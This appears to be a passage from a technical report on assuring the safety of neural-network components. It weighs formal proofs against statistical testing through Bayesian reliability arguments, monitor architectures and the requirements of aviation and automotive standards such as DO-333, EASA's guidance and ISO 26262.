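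Confidence that the system is perfect also improves long-range predictions. A failure-free test record alone gives only an even chance that the system will handle as many demands again without failure. Adding a prior probability of 0.9 that the system is perfect raises that chance to at least 97 percent, and it stays at or above 90 percent for any number of further demands.

The calculation assumes that the tests could reveal whatever the proof missed. Often the same specification defines both the property to prove and what counts as a test failure, so an omission affects both. Suppose 0.02 of the 0.1 doubt is about errors that the tests cannot detect, and the imperfect pfd is again 10⁻³. After 3,000 tests, the expected pfd is 2.6 × 10⁻⁵, nearly five times the earlier figure, and further tests barely reduce it.

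### Where the 0.9 could come from

The prior is a judgement about everything that could make a proof a poor guide to the component's behaviour. For conventional software, Rushby ranks the wrong property or assumptions as the greatest danger, followed by gaps in the proof, such as an unproved translation into executable code, and then errors in the proof tool. To keep the probability of imperfection to about 10⁻⁴, Rushby would allot 10⁻⁵ to the tool and most of the rest to the other two dangers. An assessor who needs only a 0.9 probability of perfection could allow 6 percent for a wrong property or assumptions, 3 percent for gaps and 1 percent for the tool. With neural networks, even 1 percent may be too little for the tool, since none of the leading verifiers that Szász and colleagues tested was sound for networks as deployed.

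Track records offer limited help. By the 3/p rule, supporting a figure of 10⁻⁴ would take about 30,000 comparable programs, all of them perfect, and nobody can confirm that even one program is perfect. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* uses operating experience with earlier, similar systems, but a system with a clean record may only have been lucky. All three of the verified distributed systems described earlier had bugs, so 0.9 looks high for a whole system. None of the bugs was in a proved protocol, so 0.9 is easier to defend for a small component that the proof covers completely.

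A published theorem can also be wrong for years before anyone notices. Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, describe a timing analysis for the CAN bus, which carries messages between a car's computers. Researchers published a proof of the analysis in 1994, and manufacturers used it to check the systems in at least 20 million cars. In 2007, other researchers found a flaw that could cause unsafe timings to be classified as safe. Burns and Littlewood report that no missed deadlines would have resulted, because the designs had enough slack, by luck or caution.

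*A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) derives a different kind of prior for a neural network from proofs of local robustness. Suppose all inputs lie on a line and are equally likely, and proofs around correctly labelled points cover 99.9 percent of the line. The pfd is then at most 10⁻³, provided that the verifier is right and the true label never changes within a covered stretch. The assessor assigns a probability to those conditions, such as 0.9, and updates it with operating data using conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor doesn't have to believe that the network is perfect, but the proofs must cover nearly all of the operational profile, which is far harder for camera images than for points on a line.

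### Two channels

The Sizewell B power station has two systems that can shut down its reactor. One runs about 100,000 lines of software, and the other is much simpler and hard-wired. Either can act alone, so the reactor is in danger only if both fail on the same demand. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, show how to bound the probability of this for a complex channel A, which has a test record, and a simple channel B, which may be perfect:

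P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

The inequality holds because a perfect B never fails, and it holds even if an imperfect B fails whenever A does. If A has a pfd of 10⁻³ and B is imperfect with probability 10⁻², the bound is 10⁻⁵. Supporting that figure by direct testing would take about 300,000 demands without a failure.

Multiplying the pfds of two ordinary channels would be a mistake, because the same demands can be hard for both. Suppose the same 1 percent of demands are hard for both channels, and each channel fails on a tenth of these and on no others. Each has a pfd of 10⁻³, so the product is 10⁻⁶, but they fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴. Whether B is imperfect, by contrast, is a fixed fact about B that does not vary between easy and hard demands, so knowing that B is imperfect gives no information about whether A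 will fail on the next demand.

That argument works if somebody knows the two probabilities. But an assessor has only beliefs about them, and the beliefs may be linked. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the engineers misunderstood the requirements of both channels. If they did, A fails on one demand in 10 and B is certainly imperfect; otherwise neither ever fails. The averages are still 10⁻³ for A and 10⁻² for B, but the worst-case probability that both fail is now 0.01 × 0.1 = 10⁻³, the same as for A alone.

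Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C for causes that could defeat both channels:

P(both fail) ≤ C + P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

Littlewood and Rushby suggest 10⁻⁵ for C, a limit that British nuclear assessors already use for common causes, which makes the total 2 × 10⁻⁵. Improving both channels to 10⁻⁴ would cut the product to 10⁻⁸, but C would keep the total at about 10⁻⁵. They also describe a later result by Littlewood and Povyakalo, under the slogan "multiply the claims and add the doubts", that doesn't require the assessor's beliefs about the two channels to be independent. An assessor who is 95 percent sure that A's pfd is below 10⁻⁴, and 90 percent sure that B's probability of imperfection is below 10⁻⁴, can be 85 percent sure that the system's pfd is below 10⁻⁸. That leaves a 15 percent doubt, and the result doesn't limit how high the pfd could be if the doubt is justified.

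### Can a learned component be perfect?

Bensalem and colleagues doubt that possible perfection suits learned components, because their failures are too easy to find. This objection is decisive for an ordinary image classifier, because a single failure reduces the probability of perfection to zero, and a classifier that mislabels one test image in 50 has already failed. Two members of the group, Xingyu Zhao and Xiaowei Huang, had been more hopeful in 2020, when they and their co-authors proposed treating the whole development process as an attempt to produce a possibly perfect network, meaning one whose only errors are on inputs whose true label is uncertain.

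Part of the objection disappears if the assessor asks for slightly less than perfection. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, replaces the perfect channel with a "quasi-perfect" one, whose pfd is tiny but may not be zero. Suppose an assessor is 90 percent sure that a component's pfd is at most 10⁻⁵. After 3,000 failure-free tests, the worst-case expected pfd is 2.3 × 10⁻⁵, compared with 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ for exact perfection. So the calculation does not require a component with no faults, but it still fails for a network with a known error rate of one in 50.

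Another reply is to claim perfection only for a narrow property. Burns and Littlewood apply the two-channel argument to deadlines alone. Their simple channel B contains only the critical code, on hardware simple enough for engineers to calculate the code's longest possible running time. They think an assessor could put the probability that channel B ever misses a deadline below 10⁻³. If channel A misses one deadline in 10,000 hours, both channels would miss the same deadline less than once in 10 million hours. They argue that beliefs about the two channels are independent here because measured and calculated running times rest on different assumptions.

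A neural network could be a good candidate for this claim, since a typical network performs the same operations on every image. The proved properties of the collision-avoidance networks are also candidates. But those same networks can steer an aircraft into a collision, so a narrow claim becomes credible by leaving out much of what matters. The safety case needs other evidence for what the claim omits.

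### Proving the monitor

The remaining reply leaves the network unproved and gives the claim of perfection to something simpler that watches over it. Littlewood and Rushby analyse this arrangement for aircraft, where a complex system does the work and a monitor raises an alarm if it becomes unsafe. The rate of undetected failures is at most

M + (failure rate of the main system) × P(monitor is imperfect)

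where M covers whatever the two share, such as sensors. If a lane keeper leaves its lane once in 1,000 hours and its monitor is imperfect with probability 10⁻³, the product is one undetected failure in a million hours. But if both rely on the same camera, and the camera misleads both once in 20,000 hours, M is 50 times larger than the product.

A monitor also creates a new danger because it can raise false alarms. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that if a false alarm could cause serious harm, the monitor may need a probability of imperfection of about 10⁻⁶ with respect to false alarms. A figure of 10⁻³ could be enough if tests also show that even an imperfect monitor would rarely raise one. For a car on a motorway, where a false alarm might cause sudden braking, the requirement on false alarms could be harder to meet than the one on missed dangers.

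A monitor can do exactly what its designers specified and still cause harm. On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, a monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast. The monitor triggered a reset that blanked the displays while the pilots were trying to recover. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that perfection is the wrong measure of how well a monitored quantity reflects real danger, because the match varies between situations. Engineers have to estimate the match as a reliability, so they still need tests after proving that the monitor meets its specification.

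Jackson and colleagues describe several designs that confine the proof to a small part of the system. The Boeing 777 has a secondary controller, based on the control laws of the older 747, that keeps the aircraft within the limits of the simpler design. In a scheme called Simplex, engineers identify the region of states from which a conservative controller can always recover. A high-performance controller, which may be a neural network, has full control inside that region, and the conservative one takes over at its boundary.

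These designs help less when perception is the weak point. Jackson and colleagues want a car's monitor to be verifiable, to intervene only when necessary and to catch dangers in a wide range of conditions. They argue that an ordinary monitor cannot meet all three goals. For example, a monitor might use lidar, a laser scanner, to look for obstacles in falling snow. If it brakes when 10 percent of the laser points are close, snow will stop the car on an empty road, but if it waits until 90 percent are close, the car may hit a motorcycle. Software that distinguishes snowflakes from obstacles would solve this, but it would probably be too complex to verify.

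In this design, the main system gives the monitor a certificate for each proposed action. To drive on, for example, it selects laser points showing that light travelled unobstructed along the path ahead. The sensor signs its readings electronically, so the main system can choose among them but cannot invent them. The monitor checks the signatures and whether the points are dense enough to rule out an obstacle above a certain size. Checking the points is much simpler than finding them, so the monitor can be small enough to prove correct. If the network chooses badly, the certificate fails and the car brakes unnecessarily, but it doesn't drive into an obstacle. A sensor fault can still make both the main system and the monitor fail, so the sensors still contribute to M.

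### Adding up small regions

Some tasks have no simple monitor, and then the safety case needs a failure rate for the network itself. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, build one from local results. They divide the input space into small cells and calculate

pfd = O₁λ₁ + O₂λ₂ + … + Oₘλₘ

where Oᵢ is the probability that an input falls in cell i, according to the operational profile, and λᵢ is the share of inputs in that cell that the network gets wrong. A verifier or a sampling method can supply λᵢ. If a proof shows that the network labels 95 percent of a cell correctly, for instance, the assessor can count the other 5 percent as failures.

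Each cell needs a true label. Zhao and colleagues make the cells narrower than the smallest distance between any two examples with different labels, and assume that the true label is constant within each cell. A cell that contains examples takes their label. If examples with different labels still share a cell, they count the whole cell as wrong. For an empty cell, they choose the label by a vote among the network's own predictions, which is risky because a network that is wrong throughout an empty region will appear to be right there.

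| Data | Cells examined | Ordinary test error | Estimated pfd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points in a square | 62,500 | 1.8% | 0.49% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 170,000 | 2.4% | 3.7% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 23,000 | 8.5% | 23.4% |

*Results from Zhao and colleagues.*

For the photographs, the estimate is almost three times the ordinary test error because the method also samples altered versions of each image, on which the network often fails. Whether the estimate is more accurate than the test error depends on whether such alterations occur in use. Zhao and colleagues assume that all inputs within a cell are equally likely, which may be reasonable for random camera noise but not for fog or a change of angle.

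For the points in a square, the upper confidence limit that Zhao and colleagues report doesn't match the variance they list. They give a limit of 0.4899 percent at 97.5 percent confidence, barely above their estimate of 0.4891 percent. Their formula adds 1.96 standard deviations to the estimate, so a variance of 0.000004 should give a limit of about 0.88 percent. The formula gives the published limit only if 0.000004 is the standard deviation. They report no limits for the two image sets.

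The number of cells is the main obstacle. A square cut into 250 strips each way has 62,500 cells. Each of the lane keeper's images consists of 7,056 numbers, and just halving the range of each number would give about 10²¹²⁴ cells. For digits and photographs, Zhao and colleagues used a learned model to compress each image to 8 or 16 numbers and examined only the most probable cells in the smaller space. The photographs still took 6.7 seconds per cell, or about 43 hours in total. If the chosen cells cover 99 percent of the operational profile, a cautious assessor must count the other 1 percent as failures, so the bound cannot fall below 0.01.

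Proofs lose much of their value in this sum when inputs have many dimensions. If a verifier proves that the network is right in a region 99.9 percent as wide as its cell, that region fills 99.8 percent of the cell in two dimensions but less than a thousandth of it in 7,056. The proof then adds almost nothing to the sum unless it covers the whole cell. The assumption that the label is constant within a cell is also doubtful. The distance between photographs in a data set gives little evidence about the images between them, and Bartoldson and colleagues found that small changes can remove the object from at least 7 percent of such photographs.

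In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), Dong, Huang and colleagues extend the method and place its result in a full safety case, with case studies on a simulated underwater vehicle and a real ground vehicle. They start from possible accidents, trace each one back through a fault tree (a diagram of which combinations of failures can cause it), and work out how often the network can be allowed to fail. Only dangerous errors count towards that limit. If a network reads traffic lights, mistaking red for green is dangerous, while the opposite mistake mainly causes delay. The raw error rates in the table above would be unacceptable for almost any safety function, but some of those errors may be harmless.

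### Tests of a proof's assumptions

Recent work often reverses the roles, so that tests supply an assumption and a proof draws the consequences. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) does this for a learned model of a robot's motion, and Peper and colleagues do it for perception errors. Peper and colleagues also estimate the probability, 1 − γ, that their model still fits a new environment. If it fits, a run is safe with probability at least 1 − β. To get one figure, an assessor can count every misfit as a failure:

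P(safe run) ≥ (1 − γ) × (1 − β)

Suppose the proof guarantees a safe run with probability 0.9, and the model fits the new environment with probability 0.8. The combined guarantee is then only 0.72, even if the machine would never fail there. Both steps are conservative, so multiplying their probabilities gives an even more conservative result. The combined claim may be valid but too weak to use, which is a good reason to report the two parts separately as well.

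### Confidence in the whole argument

A real safety case contains dozens of claims, and most have no probability of failure on demand (pfd). If the argument is deductive, meaning that its conclusion must be true when all its premises are, the doubt about the conclusion is at most the sum of the doubts about the premises. Ten premises with 1 percent doubt each leave at most 10 percent doubt about the conclusion. With a hundred such premises, the limit reaches 100 percent and guarantees no confidence, although the actual doubt may be much smaller if the premises tend to hold or fail together.

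Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed an approach called Assurance 2.0 to judge such arguments. They want each step to be deductive where possible, with a separate claim to justify it. Dong and colleagues' safety case similarly replaces "the system is acceptably safe" with "the system meets these requirements" and requires a side-claim to explain why meeting them makes the system safe enough. In Assurance 2.0, reviewers also search for defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim might be false or a step might not follow. For example, a proof is undermined if the verifier analysed a different file from the one in the car, and a test record is undermined if the test routes had no fog. The developer must answer each defeater or record it as a remaining doubt, and the case is ready when no credible new information would change the decision. This makes shared assumptions easier to find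 than a single multiplication does, but it depends on reviewers thinking of the right defeaters.

Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend measuring the weight of evidence by how well it separates a true claim from a false one. One such measure is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A record of 3,000 safe trips is certain if the lane keeper never fails and has a probability of 0.05 if it fails once in 1,000 trips, so the ratio is 20. For a proof, the ratio is the share of safe networks that the verifier certifies divided by the share of unsafe networks that it certifies. If the proven property is only loosely related to safety, the verifier might certify 80 percent of the safe networks and 20 percent of the unsafe ones, for a ratio of 4. With a property that only 1 percent of unsafe networks have, the ratio would be 80, and the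 proof would outweigh the tests.

Almost nobody has measured this ratio for a real property, but the steering study by Ghalan and colleagues allows a rough estimate. Outside clear weather, the verifier certified five of the seven cases in which the car stayed in its lane and none of the five in which it left. With only five such failures, the false-approval rate could still be as high as 45 percent at 95 percent confidence, so these results support a ratio of only about 1.6. Even that figure assumes the cases are independent and ignores that driving results helped set the threshold. Verifying a few hundred small networks and then driving each in the simulator would give a much better estimate.

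## How much credit do standards and regulators give each kind of evidence?

Regulators have to decide which evidence to accept without waiting for such estimates. In aviation, a company that applies for certification (the applicant) must meet a list of objectives, such as showing that its software satisfies its requirements. Regulators give a method credit when they accept its results as meeting an objective. If they give a proof credit for an objective that engineers usually meet by testing, the applicant can omit those tests.

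### Proofs in ordinary avionics software

In 2011, the standards bodies RTCA and EUROCAE published DO-178C, the usual route to approval for software on civil aircraft. It has no legal force, but American and European authorities accept it. Each piece of software has a level from A to E, depending on how much harm its failure could cause. Level A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, has 71 objectives, while Level D, for software whose failure would have only minor effects, has 26.

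Engineers meet these objectives mainly through reviews and through tests derived from the requirements. From level C upwards, they must also measure how much of the code those tests run (structural coverage). If a line never runs, the engineers may have forgotten a test or a requirement, or the line may do something that nobody asked for. Estimates of failure rates earn almost no credit. DO-178C gives no guidance on predicting software reliability because its drafters lacked confidence in the available methods. Reaching level A doesn't entitle an applicant to claim any particular failure rate.

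The DO-333 supplement lets applicants replace some of this work with formal analysis. They must state the property in a notation with an exact mathematical meaning, show that the analysis method is sound, and justify every assumption. Suppose a conventional steering program limits every command to 10 degrees. Under DO-178C alone, engineers would test it with commands of 9, 10 and 11 degrees and some invalid values. Under DO-333, a proof that the output never exceeds 10 degrees can replace those tests. If the engineers analysed the source code, they must also show that the compiler preserved the property in the machine code. Airbus had replaced some tests of single functions with proofs in software for the A380 before the supplement existed.

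Under DO-333, a proof cannot replace tests of the finished software on the aircraft's own computer. The steering limit might be correct but take effect too late because another program is using the processor, or the steering software might read its input from the wrong sensor. The rule is consistent with Fetzer's point that a proof about a program cannot guarantee how a physical machine will behave when it runs that program.

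A proof doesn't run the code, so engineers also need a substitute for structural coverage. DO-333 requires them to show that the proof covers each requirement completely, that the requirements specify an output for every input condition, that data flows only where it should, and that the requirements account for all of the code.

Neither version suits a neural network. Structural coverage has the same weakness as neuron coverage, since a single test can bring it to 100 percent, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer note in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. Slides by Collins Aerospace (2023) add that it cannot detect unintended behaviour or missing requirements. The substitute in DO-333 fails for the lane keeper because nobody can specify the right command for every possible image. It is more promising for the collision-avoidance networks, whose designers have a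 table of the right advice for every situation. However, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* notes that researchers have formally verified only selected properties of networks, not agreement with a complete table of this kind.

### EASA's guidance on learned components

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed a separate set of objectives for machine learning, which it calls learning assurance. The applicant has to show that the developers found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the network performs well enough, copes with new inputs and is robust. For each objective, EASA's *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, published in March 2024, describes the evidence that the agency expects to accept:

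| What the applicant must show | Evidence from tests | Role of formal methods |
|---|---|---|
| The trained network performs well enough | Results on held-out data, which the developers did not use in training | None stated |
| The trained network meets its requirements | Requirements-based tests, "recommended" | None stated |
| The trained network is robust in adverse conditions | Cases such as snow and fog, inputs from outside the operating conditions, and adversarial inputs | "Promising", but so far limited to local evaluations |
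| Converting the network for the aircraft's computer has not harmed its properties | The same results on the same test data | An example of the methods that EASA expects to be necessary |
| The network meets its requirements once it is installed on that computer | Requirements-based tests, "necessary" | None stated |

*Selected objectives from EASA's 2024 guidance.*

For robustness, the guidance gives formal methods a smaller role than the word "promising" suggests. In its example, developers use a solver to search for adversarial inputs, then add the ones it finds to the training data. This is falsification, which doesn't require a completed proof.

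EASA's strongest wording on proof concerns the conversion of the trained network into the installed one. After training, engineers may change the network's file format, round its weights and move it to a different processor. A proof could show that, for every input in a given set, the outputs of the old and new versions differ by no more than a stated tolerance. This would close the gap between the verified network and the installed one, where Szász and colleagues found leading verifiers unsound. But the guidance also mentions checking the conversion by running both versions on the same test data, so a proof isn't compulsory. EASA adds that graphics processors will need separate guidance, partly because their internal timing can vary from run to run.

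EASA also asks for a statistical bound on the generalisation gap, the difference between a network's error rate on its training data and its error rate on new inputs from the same source. The bound has the form

P(gap < ε) > 1 − δ

and one formula in the guidance calculates it from the number of training examples, N, and the VC dimension, d, which measures how many different patterns a type of network can fit:

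gap < √((d × log(2N/d) + log(1/δ))/N)

Suppose d is 100,000, the developers have a million training images, and δ is 0.05. The formula then gives a gap of up to 0.55, so a network that is wrong on 1 percent of its training images could be wrong on 56 percent of new ones. Reducing the gap to 0.01 would take about 12 billion training images. EASA accepts that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks and allows applicants to derive a bound from held-out data instead, a method that works for networks of any size. By a standard calculation, about 15,000 independent test images are enough to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the true error rate is at most one percentage point above the measured rate. That margin is still very coarse for a safety function.

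EASA also warns that if poor results lead to another round of training, the applicant may need a new, independent test set.

In 2023 EASA and Collins Aerospace published ForMuLA, a joint report on where formal methods could help meet the learning-assurance objectives. Its worked example is a network that estimates the remaining life of a mechanical bearing. The formal properties specified for the network don't cover how accurate its estimates are on real bearings, which engineers have to establish with data. The report argues for using proofs alongside tests but doesn't say how many tests a proof could replace.

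The guidance is still changing. EASA (2026) proposed a third issue in June, with comments due by August 12. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and operations with no person present. EASA is developing binding rules separately. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026, and EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that this would link the general framework to existing aviation regulations. EASA also said the requirements would depend on how much authority the AI has and how much its failure would affect safety. These criteria determine how much evidence an applicant needs, but they don't favour proofs over tests.

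In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) set out a principle about tools that could matter more for proofs. If an organisation relies on an AI tool's output without checking it, the tool itself should go through qualification, a formal assessment of whether it is fit for that use. If something independent fully verifies the output, qualification may be unnecessary. An AI model that writes proofs might therefore not need qualification if a separate checker confirms each proof.

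### The joint standard and the FAA

EASA and its American counterpart, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), would both prefer a shared industry standard. Two standards bodies, EUROCAE and SAE International, have been working on one, ARP6983/ED-324, since 2019. Draft 7, described in their presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and finish learning before they go into service. Applicants can't use it for functions above level C.

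The presentation calls the approach performance-based, on the grounds that safety in machine learning is "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". This favours measurements on representative data. A proof could still show that a performance requirement holds throughout a region of inputs, but the presentation doesn't give proofs special status or specify how many tests a proof can replace. The first ballot on the draft drew about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 the committee aimed to publish in June 2026, while a EUROCAE page on its working group, WG-114, gave a target of December 31, 2026.

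According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA worries instead that the draft puts too much emphasis on how developers work and too little on evaluating the finished network. The FAA has listed six characteristics for which it expects applicants to set requirements and supply evidence. Two of them, the expected error and the level of confidence, are statistical. A third is sensitivity, meaning how much the output changes when the input changes slightly, and here a robustness proof would be directly useful. A fourth is the completeness of the data, which no proof about the network can establish. The list doesn't rank proofs and tests, but from the FAA's point of view both have an advantage over training records because they provide evidence about the network that will fly.

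### A network that went through the FAA

The best-documented precedent is a cruise-altitude adviser from Collins Aerospace. A small network recommends an efficient altitude to the pilot, who makes the decision. It replaces an algorithm that needed much more computation. Collins chose this function, which is at level D, because a bad recommendation would do little harm.

Existing rules had no procedure for approving a network, so Collins and the FAA used an issue paper, a document in which the authority and an applicant agree on how to show compliance in an unusual case. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, Collins submitted a description of the network and its operating conditions, an account of the training data and process, and test results on accuracy, reliability and the criteria for the advice. The FAA approved the issue paper, which applies to several of its equipment standards. Kyle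 Ford of Collins told a panel that the work with the FAA took more than a year and was meant to test the certification path rather than to offer pilots a new capability (Evans, 2025, *Certifying the Future*).

Bezzecchi and colleagues do not mention a proof, and Cofer, one of the three, works for Collins and would have had reason to report one. Yet the adviser looks easy to verify, because the network is small and the original algorithm provides a reference for its outputs. The most likely explanation is that Collins didn't need a proof. Level D has no structural coverage objective, so requirements-based tests can meet the DO-178C objectives without anyone having to explain what each part of the network is for. The approval shows that tests can be sufficient when little is at stake, but not how much credit the FAA would have given a proof.

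No public safety case for a certified or fielded learned system appears to rely on a proof about its network. The collision-avoidance networks are among the networks researchers have verified most often, but they are research prototypes, and the industry standard for ACAS Xu uses the original tables. Applicants usually keep their evidence confidential, so a proof may have contributed to an approval without outsiders knowing.

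### Road vehicles and general standards

ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for cars, comes closest to ranking the two kinds of evidence. For checking small units of ordinary software, it highly recommends requirements-based tests at all four of its risk levels, but recommends formal verification less strongly and only at the two highest. Krook and colleagues note that ISO 26262 covers formal methods only for software architecture and units, where engineers treat a program as something that turns inputs into outputs. It makes no recommendation about proofs for feedback systems, such as a car that steers in response to the effects of its own steering.

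Krook and colleagues show what a proof could contribute there. They assume that society would tolerate an automated car hitting a pedestrian at more than 40 kilometres an hour once in a billion hours, and that a pedestrian steps into the road once in 1,000 hours on city streets with a speed of 50 kilometres an hour. The car may therefore hit at most one in a million of these pedestrians at more than 40 kilometres an hour. Their proof, described earlier, rules out such collisions only under certain conditions, so the engineers divide the one-in-a-million allowance among the ways those conditions could fail and use tests to check each share. Under this scheme, the proof gets credit for the step from component requirements to the safety of the car, but not for the components themselves.

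ISO 26262 also fits learned components badly. Ghalan and colleagues observe that it assigns requirements to components whose failure modes engineers can list, and listing them is very hard for a network that turns camera images directly into steering commands. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It requires a safety argument about the AI component, supported by evidence about its data, design and performance, and developers must justify their choice of methods. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, similarly requires a safety case and lists many topics that the case must address. It doesn't set a pass mark for road tests or prescribe a particular verification method, and an assessor decides whether the argument is good enough.

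ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, covers only formal methods for neural networks. It explains how to express robustness as a precise property and how to check it, which is useful to a team that has already decided to attempt a proof. A companion report divides methods for assessing robustness into statistical, formal and empirical. Neither document gives a formula for how much weight each kind of method should get in a safety case.

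AMLAS, the University of York's method for building the machine-learning part of a safety case, is the most explicit about accepting both proofs and tests. In its verification stage, developers can use test results, formal verification or both as evidence that a model meets its safety requirements. The tests must use held-out data, and a proof needs a formal version of the safety requirement. The developer still has to persuade the reader of the safety case that the evidence is sufficient.

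### The missing exchange rate

None of these documents specifies how many tests a proof can replace. DO-333 comes closest, since it lets a proof replace every test that engineers would otherwise run for a requirement, although tests on the real computer remain compulsory. The substitution is all-or-nothing, so an applicant cannot use a proof to reduce a test campaign from 21,000 trips to 3,000, as the conservative Bayesian calculation in the previous section would allow.

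Regulators have good reason to avoid a fixed rate at which proofs replace tests. The number of tests saved depends on how far the proof raises an assessor's confidence, and the applicant has an interest in a high figure. A proof that a digit reader ignores faint noise also deserves less credit than a proof that two aircraft never collide, so a single rate would make little sense. But under case-by-case judgement, a company deciding whether to pay for a proof cannot predict how much credit it will get, while it knows that every authority will accept well-designed tests. If companies therefore submit only tests, authorities gain no experience of judging proofs about networks.

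Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will initially accept learned components only at levels C and D, and that the committee drafting ARP6983/ED-324 has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B. At levels C and D, the tolerable failure rates are high enough that testing can supply much of the evidence. A proof would help an applicant most at level A, where testing cannot feasibly demonstrate the required rate, but neither EASA's initial policy nor the draft standard offers a route to approval for a learned component at that level.
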